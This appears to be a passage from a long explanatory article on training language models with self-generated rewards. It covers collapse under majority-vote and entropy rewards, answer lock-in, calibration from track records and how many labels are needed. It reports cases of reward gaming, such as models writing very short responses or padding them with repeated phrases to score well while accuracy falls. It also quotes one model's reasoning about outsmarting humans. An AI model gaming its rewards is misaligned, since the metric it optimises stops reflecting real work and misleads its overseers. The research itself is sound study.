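Agreement-based rewards compare several responses to a question. Some versions also count votes on a reworded question, or votes from several models. Certainty-based rewards measure how sure the model was while writing a single response. One multiplies the probabilities of all the words in the response. Others reward low entropy, meaning the model puts most of its probability on a few next words. Another, self-certainty, measures how far the probabilities for the next word are from an even spread over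 the vocabulary.

He and colleagues argue that all these rewards sharpen the model's starting distribution. For the majority vote, let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training continued with the same pseudo-label until it reached the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the new probability would be

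$$p^{*} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

Each round multiplies the odds on the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With β = 1, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.73, then 0.88, then 0.95. Because this calculation always measures the penalty from the latest model, the penalty slows the sharpening but never stops it. In the limit, the model always gives the majority answer, and the lines of reasoning that lead to it keep their original proportions.

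The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more probable. These assumptions don't quite guarantee that the probability reaches 1, since a probability can rise at every step and still level off below 1. Actual training makes only one small adjustment per vote, so the formula gives the fastest possible rate.

Under this theorem, as in the example of 100 questions, accuracy ends at the share of questions whose first majority answer was right. The theorem assumes that the majority answers don't change, so sharpening of this kind can't produce a model that answers 0 to every question. Sharpening explains the early gains and the levelling off better than it explains the collapse.

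### Five rewards and three kinds of failure

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on the DAPO problems. As in the earlier study, training on majority votes at first worked as well as training on correct answers, or better. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy on the test competitions fell.

They then tried five rewards and varied four training settings: the randomness of the sampling, the batch size, the penalty for moving away from the original model, and the number of responses per question. The model eventually got worse under nearly all combinations. Even when they combined the most stable settings, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

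The rewards failed in different ways. Multiplying word probabilities favours short responses. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 words scores 0.35 and one of 100 words scores 0.00003, so the model learned to write very little. The two entropy rewards average over the words, and the model learned to keep that average low by padding its responses with repeated phrases, where the next word is always obvious. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and self-certainty, and didn't collapse during one pass through the data.

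Rahman et al. found that self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried. The majority vote did better, but only with a model already specialised in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved on both mathematics and science questions and stayed stable on mathematics, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics as its rewards rose. He et al. call the eventual collapse inevitable, which seems too strong given the Qwen model's stability on mathematics and their own results with small sets of questions.

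### Why small sets of questions are safer

He et al. trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the model's rewards no longer reflected correctness. When they repeated the runs for 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512. Training on the 40 problems of an AMC competition also avoided collapse, and it improved accuracy on AIME problems as well.

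Their explanation is that a model can fit a few questions with local changes, without changing its general behaviour. They found that the model had moved about twice as far from the original after training on 512 problems as after training on 32. There may also be a simpler reason. Votes on the 32 problems soon became nearly unanimous, and from then on the rewards provided little signal for further change. With thousands of problems, the votes are always split on some, and giving the same answer to all of them is an easy way to end the disagreement.

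A model can even benefit from training on wrong answers. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. It came to give the same wrong answer to each of these problems every time, yet its accuracy on AIME and AMC problems rose. The pseudo-labels can't have taught it any mathematics. Training presumably made it more decisive in general or taught it to present its answers in the expected form, which He et al. mention as an earlier explanation of such gains.

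Experiments on single problems fit this picture. He et al. trained the model separately on each of 25 problems with an entropy reward. On 22, its preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and only its confidence grew. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Training on other problems, where the model's most confident responses were mostly wrong, also corrected the same two wrong answers. But those two were already known to respond well to sharpening, so they are weak evidence that training on errors usually helps on other problems.

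### Using collapse as a measurement

If a model's starting confidence determines how long it can self-train before collapsing, the time to collapse should indicate how good that confidence was. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the first training step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that the correct answers would have given. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. Finding the collapse step took about 1.2 billion generated tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for training all seven models on correct answers.

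This could save developers money when they choose a model to train, but the evidence is limited. In the quick version of the test, three models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and four after 112 to 195, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups. He et al. also say that the method needs no correct answers. That is true of the training, but identifying collapse does require them, because collapse is defined by comparing the rewards with those that correct answers would give.

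### A race between two answers

The sharpening theorem treats the majority answer as fixed, but when two answers are nearly tied, chance decides which becomes the majority. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often each one does.

Suppose a model gives B a probability of 0.52 and D a probability of 0.48, and each vote uses three samples. D wins the first vote 47% of the time. If a few lucky votes raise D to 0.7, it wins 78% of votes, and at 0.9 it wins 97%. Each win makes the next one more likely, so a small early lead soon becomes hard to reverse. Hwang and colleagues call a question locked when an answer's probability reaches 0.95. In runs they continued for 300 steps, none of 1,792 locked questions later changed its answer.

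To state the law, let g be the starting gap between the two answers, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and let η be the size of a training step. If each answer has its own adjustable score and η is small,

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx P\!\left(Y > \frac{g}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right),$$

where Y is a standard normal variable. The runner-up wins if the noise of the votes happens to exceed the initial gap. The constant $\bar\sigma$ adds up that noise over the whole race:

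$$\bar\sigma^2 = \int_0^\infty v(t)\,e^{-2\int_0^t r(s)\,ds}\,dt .$$

Here v is the variance of the noise at each moment and r is the rate at which a lead compounds. Early noise has almost its full effect because it has the longest time to grow, while late noise has very little effect. The winning answer is therefore usually determined long before either answer reaches 0.95.

In one simulated example with eight samples per vote, the gap between the leader and the runner-up is about half a standard deviation of the noise, and the runner-up wins 30% of the races. Doubling the gap would reduce that to about 15%. Halving the step instead would reduce it to about 23%, because each race would take more votes and more of the noise would average out.

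Answers that start well behind the two leaders almost never win under this law. Majority-vote training on one question can therefore make a right answer win if it starts as a close second, but not if the model rarely gives it. By the same chance, training can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### How one answer's update moves another

In a real network, the same parameters produce every answer's score, so an update aimed at one answer also shifts the scores of others. Hwang and colleagues describe these effects with a matrix, called a kernel, that records how much changing each answer's score moves every other score.

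Suppose B and D are tied and a third answer, F, is losing votes. An update that lowers F's score by 1 might also lower B's by 0.1 and D's by 0.3. B now leads by 0.2, although it has won no votes from D. Hwang and colleagues call this spillover. It adds a term to the law:

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx P\!\left(Y > \frac{g + s}{\sigma_K\sqrt{\eta}}\right),$$

where s is the total spillover in the leader's favour, with later effects discounted as before, and $\sigma_K$ is the noise constant with the links included. If s is negative and larger than g, the runner-up becomes the favourite. Smaller steps don't help the leader in that case, because they reduce the noise without reducing s. They make the runner-up's win more certain.

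Hwang and colleagues tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. They used 500 ten-option questions for each of three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Before training, they measured each question's kernel and simulated the race with the kernel held fixed. Then they trained the models on one question at a time and recorded which answer won.

The simulations predicted the winners better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes using only the starting probabilities, with Brier scores lower by 0.057 to 0.084. The formula with spillover did almost as well as the simulations. Without spillover, the law fitted the outcomes only if the step was made 12 to 40 times as large. However, the simulated probabilities were not well calibrated, as they were too extreme for the two smaller models and too cautious for the largest.

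Spillover also occurs between questions. When the model trained on 64 questions together, it abandoned its initial top answer on 32% of them, close to the predicted 33%, compared with 17% without sharing. Sharing also changed how often each answer letter won, much as the simulations had predicted.

This may be how the drift towards one answer for everything begins. A question stops producing updates once its votes are unanimous, but updates from other questions can still change its answer. With 64 questions, these updates soon stop as the other votes become unanimous too, which would explain why the locked answers never changed. The updates could continue long enough to change locked answers if there were thousands of questions, but Hwang and colleagues didn't test this. They studied single-letter answers, without written reasoning or a penalty for moving away from the original model, so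 their law may not apply to the mathematics experiments in which models collapsed.

### Which safeguards add information?

Several proposed safeguards change how the model uses its own answers. Yang and colleagues give more weight to votes that the model cast with high confidence, and compare that confidence with its record from earlier steps. They also weaken updates on questions with very few distinct answers (three or fewer in 32 samples). Compared with TTRL, these changes raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 22.1% to 23.5% on AIME, from 52.3% to 56.5% on AMC and from 80.4% to 81.5% on MATH-500. The gains are small compared with the remaining gap to training on correct answers. A model may give few distinct answers because it is stuck on an error or because it knows the answer, and the method weakens updates in both cases.

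Zhang and colleagues reward the reasoning as well as the answer. At each stage of a response, they compute the probability the model assigns to that response's final answer and to the answers that other responses reached. A response scores well if its answer was the most probable one from early on. Trained with this reward, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 51.8% for training with correct answers. The method should catch a response that derives 68.4 grams and then gives 0 as its answer, but the probabilities come from the model being trained, which could learn to assign 0 a high probability from the first line.

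He et al. trained a model to solve problems by having it check each of its own solutions and using its verdict as the reward. The task was to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Finding such an expression is hard, but checking one takes only a little arithmetic. This reward worked much better than one based on entropy. At around step 200 the model began to produce wrong solutions that it would accept, but its verdicts then became more accurate again and the share of correct solutions kept rising. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

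This reward comes from the model's own verdict, so it is self-generated feedback, although it has been classed as external because checking is a different task from solving. It would fail on questions where the same mistaken belief affects both solving and checking. Replacing the model's verdict with a calculator's result would make the feedback external.

Other safeguards bring in outside information. Shafayat and colleagues recommend testing the model regularly on a small set of questions with known answers and stopping when its accuracy peaks. This preserves the gains but doesn't extend them. Hwang and colleagues mention a method that uses software tools to check responses before they count as votes. They also mention several methods that only interpret the votes differently, for example by estimating rewards from the whole distribution of answers.

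Rahman and colleagues added the information before self-training began. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on worked solutions, keeping only those that ended in the correct answer. Majority-vote training then improved the model's mathematics, although it had not improved the standard instruction-trained version. Training on the final solutions without the reasoning didn't have this effect. The gains were largest when the model had also been trained beforehand on about 52 billion words and word fragments of mathematical text.

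The lock-in law suggests a way to use less outside information. On 113 of the 500 questions for the smaller Qwen model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right. The model's own outputs can show which questions could still change their leading answer, but not which answer is correct. Hwang and colleagues suggest using human labels on those questions before voting locks in an answer.

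## What external evidence keeps a self-revising system calibrated?

Human labels can correct both a model's answers and its confidence in them, and correcting confidence usually takes far fewer labels than training does.

### Correcting confidence from a track record

Suppose a system states a probability for each of its claims. Anyone can correct its confidence by keeping a record:

1. Write down each claim and its probability before anyone knows the answer.
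2. Find out from an outside source which claims were true.
3. Group the claims by stated probability and work out the share of true claims in each group.
4. The next time the system states that probability, replace it with that share.

If 70% of the claims a system gave a probability of 0.8 turned out to be true, the system corrects its next 0.8 to 0.7. After one season, the same correction would lower Otto's 0.8 for rain to 0.3.

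The record has to be long enough for luck to average out. If claims are true with probability p, the share of true claims among n independent outcomes has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

If a system makes 64 claims at a confidence of 0.8, the standard error of the fraction that come true is 0.05. Even if the system is perfectly calibrated at that level, the fraction will usually fall anywhere between 70% and 90%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many outcomes, or 256. High confidence is harder to check. If claims given 0.99 were really true only 97% of the time, a record of 64 would still contain no errors about one time in seven.

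The outcomes must also be independent. If each pair has a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because the questions come from one subject, then 64 outcomes give only about as much information as nine independent ones, and the standard error rises to 0.14. With a short record, it is safer to move the stated probability only part of the way toward the observed frequency. One method treats the stated probability as equivalent to a number of earlier outcomes, such as 20. If 6 of 10 claims given 0.8 come true, the corrected value is then (16 + 6)/30, or about 0.73.

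A self-revising system's track record describes the version that made the claims, which may differ from the current one. Huang and colleagues found that correcting a model's confidence before it revised its answers still left a high calibration error after the revisions. Such a system therefore needs checking against new outcomes for as long as it keeps changing.

### Roush's rule

Evidence about someone's reliability can also come from other people's records. The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush, in *Second Guessing* (2009), gives the example of a woman who saw a murder and is 95% sure that John did it. She then learns that psychologists have found that confident eyewitnesses are overconfident. Should she become less sure, even though she has learned nothing new about John?

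Roush's rule says that she should. Write P for the witness's degrees of belief, PR for objective probability and q for the claim that John is the murderer. Then

$$P_{\text{new}}(q) = P_{\text{old}}\big(q \,\mid\, P_{\text{old}}(q)=x \ \text{ and }\ PR(q \mid P_{\text{old}}(q)=x)=y\big) = y .$$

If a person believes q to degree x, and q has an objective probability of y when she does, then the objective probability of q is y. Under David Lewis's Principal Principle, a person's degree of belief should match what she takes the objective probability to be, so she should believe q to degree y. For example, if she is a witness who is 95% sure, and witnesses that sure are right 70% of the time, she should lower her confidence to 70%. The rule can also raise her confidence if people like her tend to be underconfident.

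The witness could then ask how reliable she is when she is 70% sure, and so on without end. Roush replies that each correction needs its own evidence. The second correction needs cases in which a witness was first 95% sure and then moved to 70%. These are rarer than the cases of 95% confidence used for the first correction, so the evidence soon runs out, and the witness should then stop. A similar shortage arises when she chooses which record to use. A record of people who saw a crime at night and under stress fits her case better than one of all witnesses, but if it contains only 16 people, an accuracy rate of 0.7 estimated from it has a standard error of 0.11.

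### Objections to the rule

One objection is that the rule is incoherent. If the witness is certain that she believes q to degree 0.95, and certain that such beliefs are right 70% of the time, she would have to believe q to degree 0.95 and to degree 0.7 at once. Roush replies that nobody should be certain of such things, because what a person believes is an empirical matter, even for that person.

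This answer is weaker than it seems. If the witness is 99% sure of both facts and her conditional probabilities follow the rule, the laws of probability already put her belief in q between 0.693 and 0.703. The rule can change a coherent person's mind only when the information about her reliability is new to her. Dawid's forecaster did not need to recalibrate because she had already taken her whole record into account. Real people and language models have rarely done so, so the rule is useful for them.

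Another objection concerns two people who reason from the same evidence, Anton correctly and Ana incorrectly, and reach opposite conclusions. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. It seems wrong that each should end up 60% confident, since only Anton reasoned well. Roush's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, discusses this as an objection to a related rule, which sets confidence equal to the expected reliability of one's guesses. Roush's own rule also depends on each person's initial confidence, but it too treats Anton and Ana alike if they were equally confident and have the same record.

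Roush's rule depends on what a person believes about her reliability, so a bad estimate produces a bad correction. The encyclopedia entry describes a doctor who has evidence that he is unreliable. He marks each of his past diagnoses as correct because he was confident in it, and so gives himself an excellent record. The record is worthless because he checked his judgment only against itself, just as Roxanne checked her fuel gauge only against its own readings. *Bayesian Recalibration* (2017) extends the rule to people who are unsure how reliable they are, but they too need evidence other than their own confidence.

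Finally, the rule sometimes gives no answer. Suppose Roush is 90% sure that her half of a dinner bill is $45, and her friend Alice is 90% sure that it is $43. If Roush considers them equally reliable, and right more than half the time, then both answers have an objective probability above 0.5. That is impossible because at most one answer can be right, so Roush can't update on it.

### How correction breaks coherence

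One system's own record can produce the same kind of conflict. Suppose that 70% of the statements it gives a probability of 0.8 prove true, and that 20% of a separate set of statements, each given 0.2, prove true. It now gives "the bridge will open this year" 0.8 and the negation 0.2. Correcting each number to match the record gives 0.7 and 0.2. The system was coherent before the correction, but its two probabilities now sum to 0.9, so a bookmaker can pay it 90 cents for two tickets, one paying $1 if the bridge opens this year and the other paying $1 if it doesn't, and be sure to collect $1.

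The conflict arises because the two groups contain different statements. If the record had included the negation of every statement in the first group, those negations would have had a probability of 0.2 and been true 30% of the time.

Entering every statement together with its negation restores coherence between the two. If the original groups are equally large, the 0.8 group is now half statements that are true 70% of the time and half negations that are true 80% of the time, so 0.8 is corrected to 0.75. By the same reasoning, 0.2 is corrected to 0.25. This is also the nearest coherent pair to 0.7 and 0.2, so by de Finetti's theorem its total squared error is lower than theirs, by 0.005, whether or not the bridge opens. However, the corrected probabilities are 0.05 away from the frequency in each original group, which raises the calibration error there from 0 to 0.0025. Someone who knows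 that the claim about the bridge belongs with the first group can avoid this error by using 0.7 and 0.3.

Including negations doesn't solve the problem for larger sets of statements. Suppose exactly one of five companies will win a contract, and the system gives each a probability of 0.2. A correction that raises each 0.2 to 0.25 makes the total 1.25, and dividing by that total returns each probability to 0.2. That is the right result because one of the five companies must win, however often other statements given a probability of 0.2 turned out to be true.

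A correction that depends only on the stated probability can't change probabilities and keep them coherent in every case. To stay coherent, it would have to give each of n equally likely options a probability of 1/n, and any k of them together k/n, which leaves every fraction unchanged. Temperature scaling adjusts the options for a single question together, so they still sum to 1, but it doesn't keep the answers to related questions coherent. Developers can correct the probabilities, repair the inconsistencies and then compare the repaired numbers with new outcomes.

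### Where the outcomes come from

| Source | Can correct | Can't correct | Does it depend on the system's beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Answers and confidence on similar questions | Mistakes in the answer key | Not unless the labeller saw the system's answer |
| Later events | Forecasts | Beliefs about what would have happened otherwise | Not unless the forecast affects the event |
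| Proof checker | Invalid steps | False axioms, or a badly translated theorem | Only in what the system tries to prove |
| Running a program | Wrong predictions of what the program does | A program that does the wrong job | Only in which programs the system writes |
| The system's own check | Errors that are easier to spot than to avoid | Mistaken beliefs behind both answer and check | Yes |

The natural way to test a forecaster is to compare its forecasts with later events. Paleka and colleagues used roughly 1,240 forecasting questions. If these were spread evenly over ten levels of confidence, each level would have about 124 outcomes. At a confidence of 0.8, the observed frequency would then have a standard error of about 0.04, if the events were independent. The main drawback is the wait, since nobody can use the outcome of a forecast for 2040 to correct their confidence before then.

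A proof checker gives feedback quickly, and it accepts a proof only if every step follows, whatever the system expected. Logical inductors rely on similar feedback from a list of theorems. But a checker doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If someone formalizes "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" but writes "whole numbers" instead of "primes", the checker will accept a trivial proof.

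### Learning from a program's output

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on programming exercises that the models set for themselves. Each exercise involves a program, an input and its output. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from a description and some examples. In the last case, Python tests the program on examples the model hasn't seen.

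Python also runs each proposed program to obtain the correct output, so nobody has to write an answer key. The reward for a solution is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, apart from penalties for errors and bad formatting. The reward for proposing an exercise is 1 minus the model's success rate on it, or 0 if the model always or never succeeds. For example, the reward for proposing an exercise that the model solves in 2 of 8 attempts is 0.75.

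With this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score, which weights programming and mathematics equally, rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected scored 48.6. The gain increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to about 13 points at 14 billion. Some of the tests are small. AIME 2025, for instance, has 30 questions, so the rise from 3.3% to 10% means three correct answers instead of one.

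The "zero" in the title refers to the training exercises. The models had already learned from a large body of human text and code. During the new training, a model chose which programs to run, and Python supplied the external evidence by determining their output. Running a program can't verify the model's reasoning for choosing it or the reasoning behind an answer. In one chain of thought, a Llama model trained this way wrote that the aim was to "outsmart" groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans.

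Zhao and colleagues report gains in accuracy, but their reward doesn't encourage calibration, because a wrong answer receives the same reward whether the model was 60% or 99% confident in it. Developers could ask the model for its confidence and subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty would be the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result of the Python check, coded as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. As with the Brier score, the model would then earn the highest expected reward by reporting its actual probability of being right.

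### How few labels are enough?

When a program can't find the answer, a small number of labels can still support training on many unlabelled questions. In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 mathematics problems with correct answers and 3,000 with pseudo-labels. The model averaged 42.6% on six tests. Training on the 1,000 labelled problems alone gave about 39.4%, and the best method without labels gave 38.3%, even though it used 45,000 problems.

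Simply adding 3,000 unlabelled problems, with a reward for low entropy, raised the result by only 0.6 points. TRAPO instead tracks how the share of correct responses to the labelled problems changes during training, and uses an unlabelled problem only if the share of responses matching its majority answer changes in a similar way. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, the model did better on every test than one trained on correct answers to all 45,000 problems. Hiding correct answers is unlikely to help in itself, so the choice of problems probably explains some of this result.

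In *GeoMin*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), largely the same group, also report better results with 10% of the labels than with full supervision. They use the labelled problems to learn how the model's internal features differ between right and wrong responses, then use these differences to decide which pseudo-labels to trust.

Which questions people label also matters. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, confirmed on three Qwen3 models that majority-vote training improves accuracy and then ruins it. Training remained stable when they used the answer key to leave out the wrong pseudo-labels. They then compared ways to choose a limited number of questions to label. Training still collapsed when they chose questions at random or by how the model's answers were distributed. It worked best when they chose the questions where the correct label would change the training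 signal most.

Suppose six of ten responses to a question give the same wrong answer. If the other four are right, the correct label reverses the training signal, rewarding the four and penalising the six. If the other four are wrong too, all ten responses get the same reward, so the correct label only cancels a harmful update. Wang and colleagues measure the label's value as the distance between the two training signals, which is 6.3 in the first case and 3.2 in the second.

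Nobody can calculate this value before obtaining the label, so the practical method uses two small classifiers trained on the labels obtained so far. The first estimates whether a pseudo-label is right, and the second estimates how valuable a correction would be. The method keeps the pseudo-labels that look reliable, requests labels for the most valuable of the rest and discards the others. With labels for 20% of the questions, it consistently beat majority-vote training and came much closer to the performance of full supervision.

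### When a model can check its own answers

Checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing it, and a model can then improve by keeping only the answers that it accepts. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the resulting gain in accuracy the generation-verification gap. For a question that a model answers correctly with probability p, let a be the probability that it accepts a right answer and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The gap is

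$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b} - p .$$

If p is 0.5, a is 0.8 and b is 0.4, two thirds of the accepted answers are right, and the gap is about 17 percentage points. If the model accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap is zero.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each question from pretrained models, then had each model judge its own responses and filtered out those it rejected. On 3,610 trivia questions, filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 models by less than one percentage point. On small sudoku puzzles, it raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from 8.8% to nearly 26%, but smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, although the rules of sudoku are easy to state. When larger models trained repeatedly on the answers they had accepted for school mathematics problems, the gain from filtering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

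When He and colleagues trained a model on an arithmetic task using its own checks, the answers were also easier to check than to find. But a useful check doesn't necessarily give calibrated confidence. When Song and colleagues had models score their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. Such scores can help rank answers, but turning them into probabilities requires questions with known answers.

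*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) complicates the result for trivia. Eight open models were taught invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could recognise a fact before they could produce it, and for most of them the gap closed with more training. This suggests that a gap exists mainly for facts a model has partly learned. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers that the web covers to different degrees.

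The researchers then changed some of the facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models gave the new answer when asked an open question, but when asked to judge possible answers, they accepted both the old and new ones. A check for contradictions would reveal that something was wrong, but only outside information could show which answer was current.

### Questions nobody can check

Every correction from a track record assumes that answers given with the same confidence are right as often on new questions as on the checked ones. Nobody can test this assumption on questions that can't be checked. Suppose a system gives 1,000 statements a probability of 0.8, people check 100 of them, and exactly 80 are true. The share of true statements among all 1,000 could still be anywhere from 8% to 98%, depending on the other 900.

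When an answer is a number, a program's output or an event with a date, people can check it, and training may already have removed many errors. A popular mistake about the causes of a war is harder to check and could survive in the training text indefinitely. The lender that refused every applicant with a low credit score had a similar gap in its record. Rewards for open-ended tasks often come from another model's judgement. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that feedback becomes more vulnerable to miscalibration and shared errors as it depends less on independent evidence.

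Some skills carry over to other domains. Zhao and colleagues trained their models only on programming exercises, yet the 7-billion-parameter coding model's average mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1. That is a gain in accuracy, not calibration, and researchers could measure it only because the mathematics problems had known answers.

Many unchecked questions could be checked with enough work, and for these a random sample is enough. If a system assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of 10,000 statements, and an expert needs a week to settle each one, checking 64 chosen at random would estimate the share that are true with a standard error of 0.05. The 64 easiest to settle would not be a representative sample. Researchers can also correct a system's confidence on some subjects and test whether the correction works on others. Success on several new subjects would be encouraging, but the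 answers there would also be known, so the correction might still fail on questions nobody has checked.

Coherence can make some external evidence relevant to claims that nobody can check directly. Suppose a system gives each of many theories a probability of 0.8, and each theory implies a different measurable result. If only 60% of those results occur, at most 60% of the theories are true, so the system's confidence is too high. If all the results occur, the theories could still all be false, because a false theory can have true consequences.
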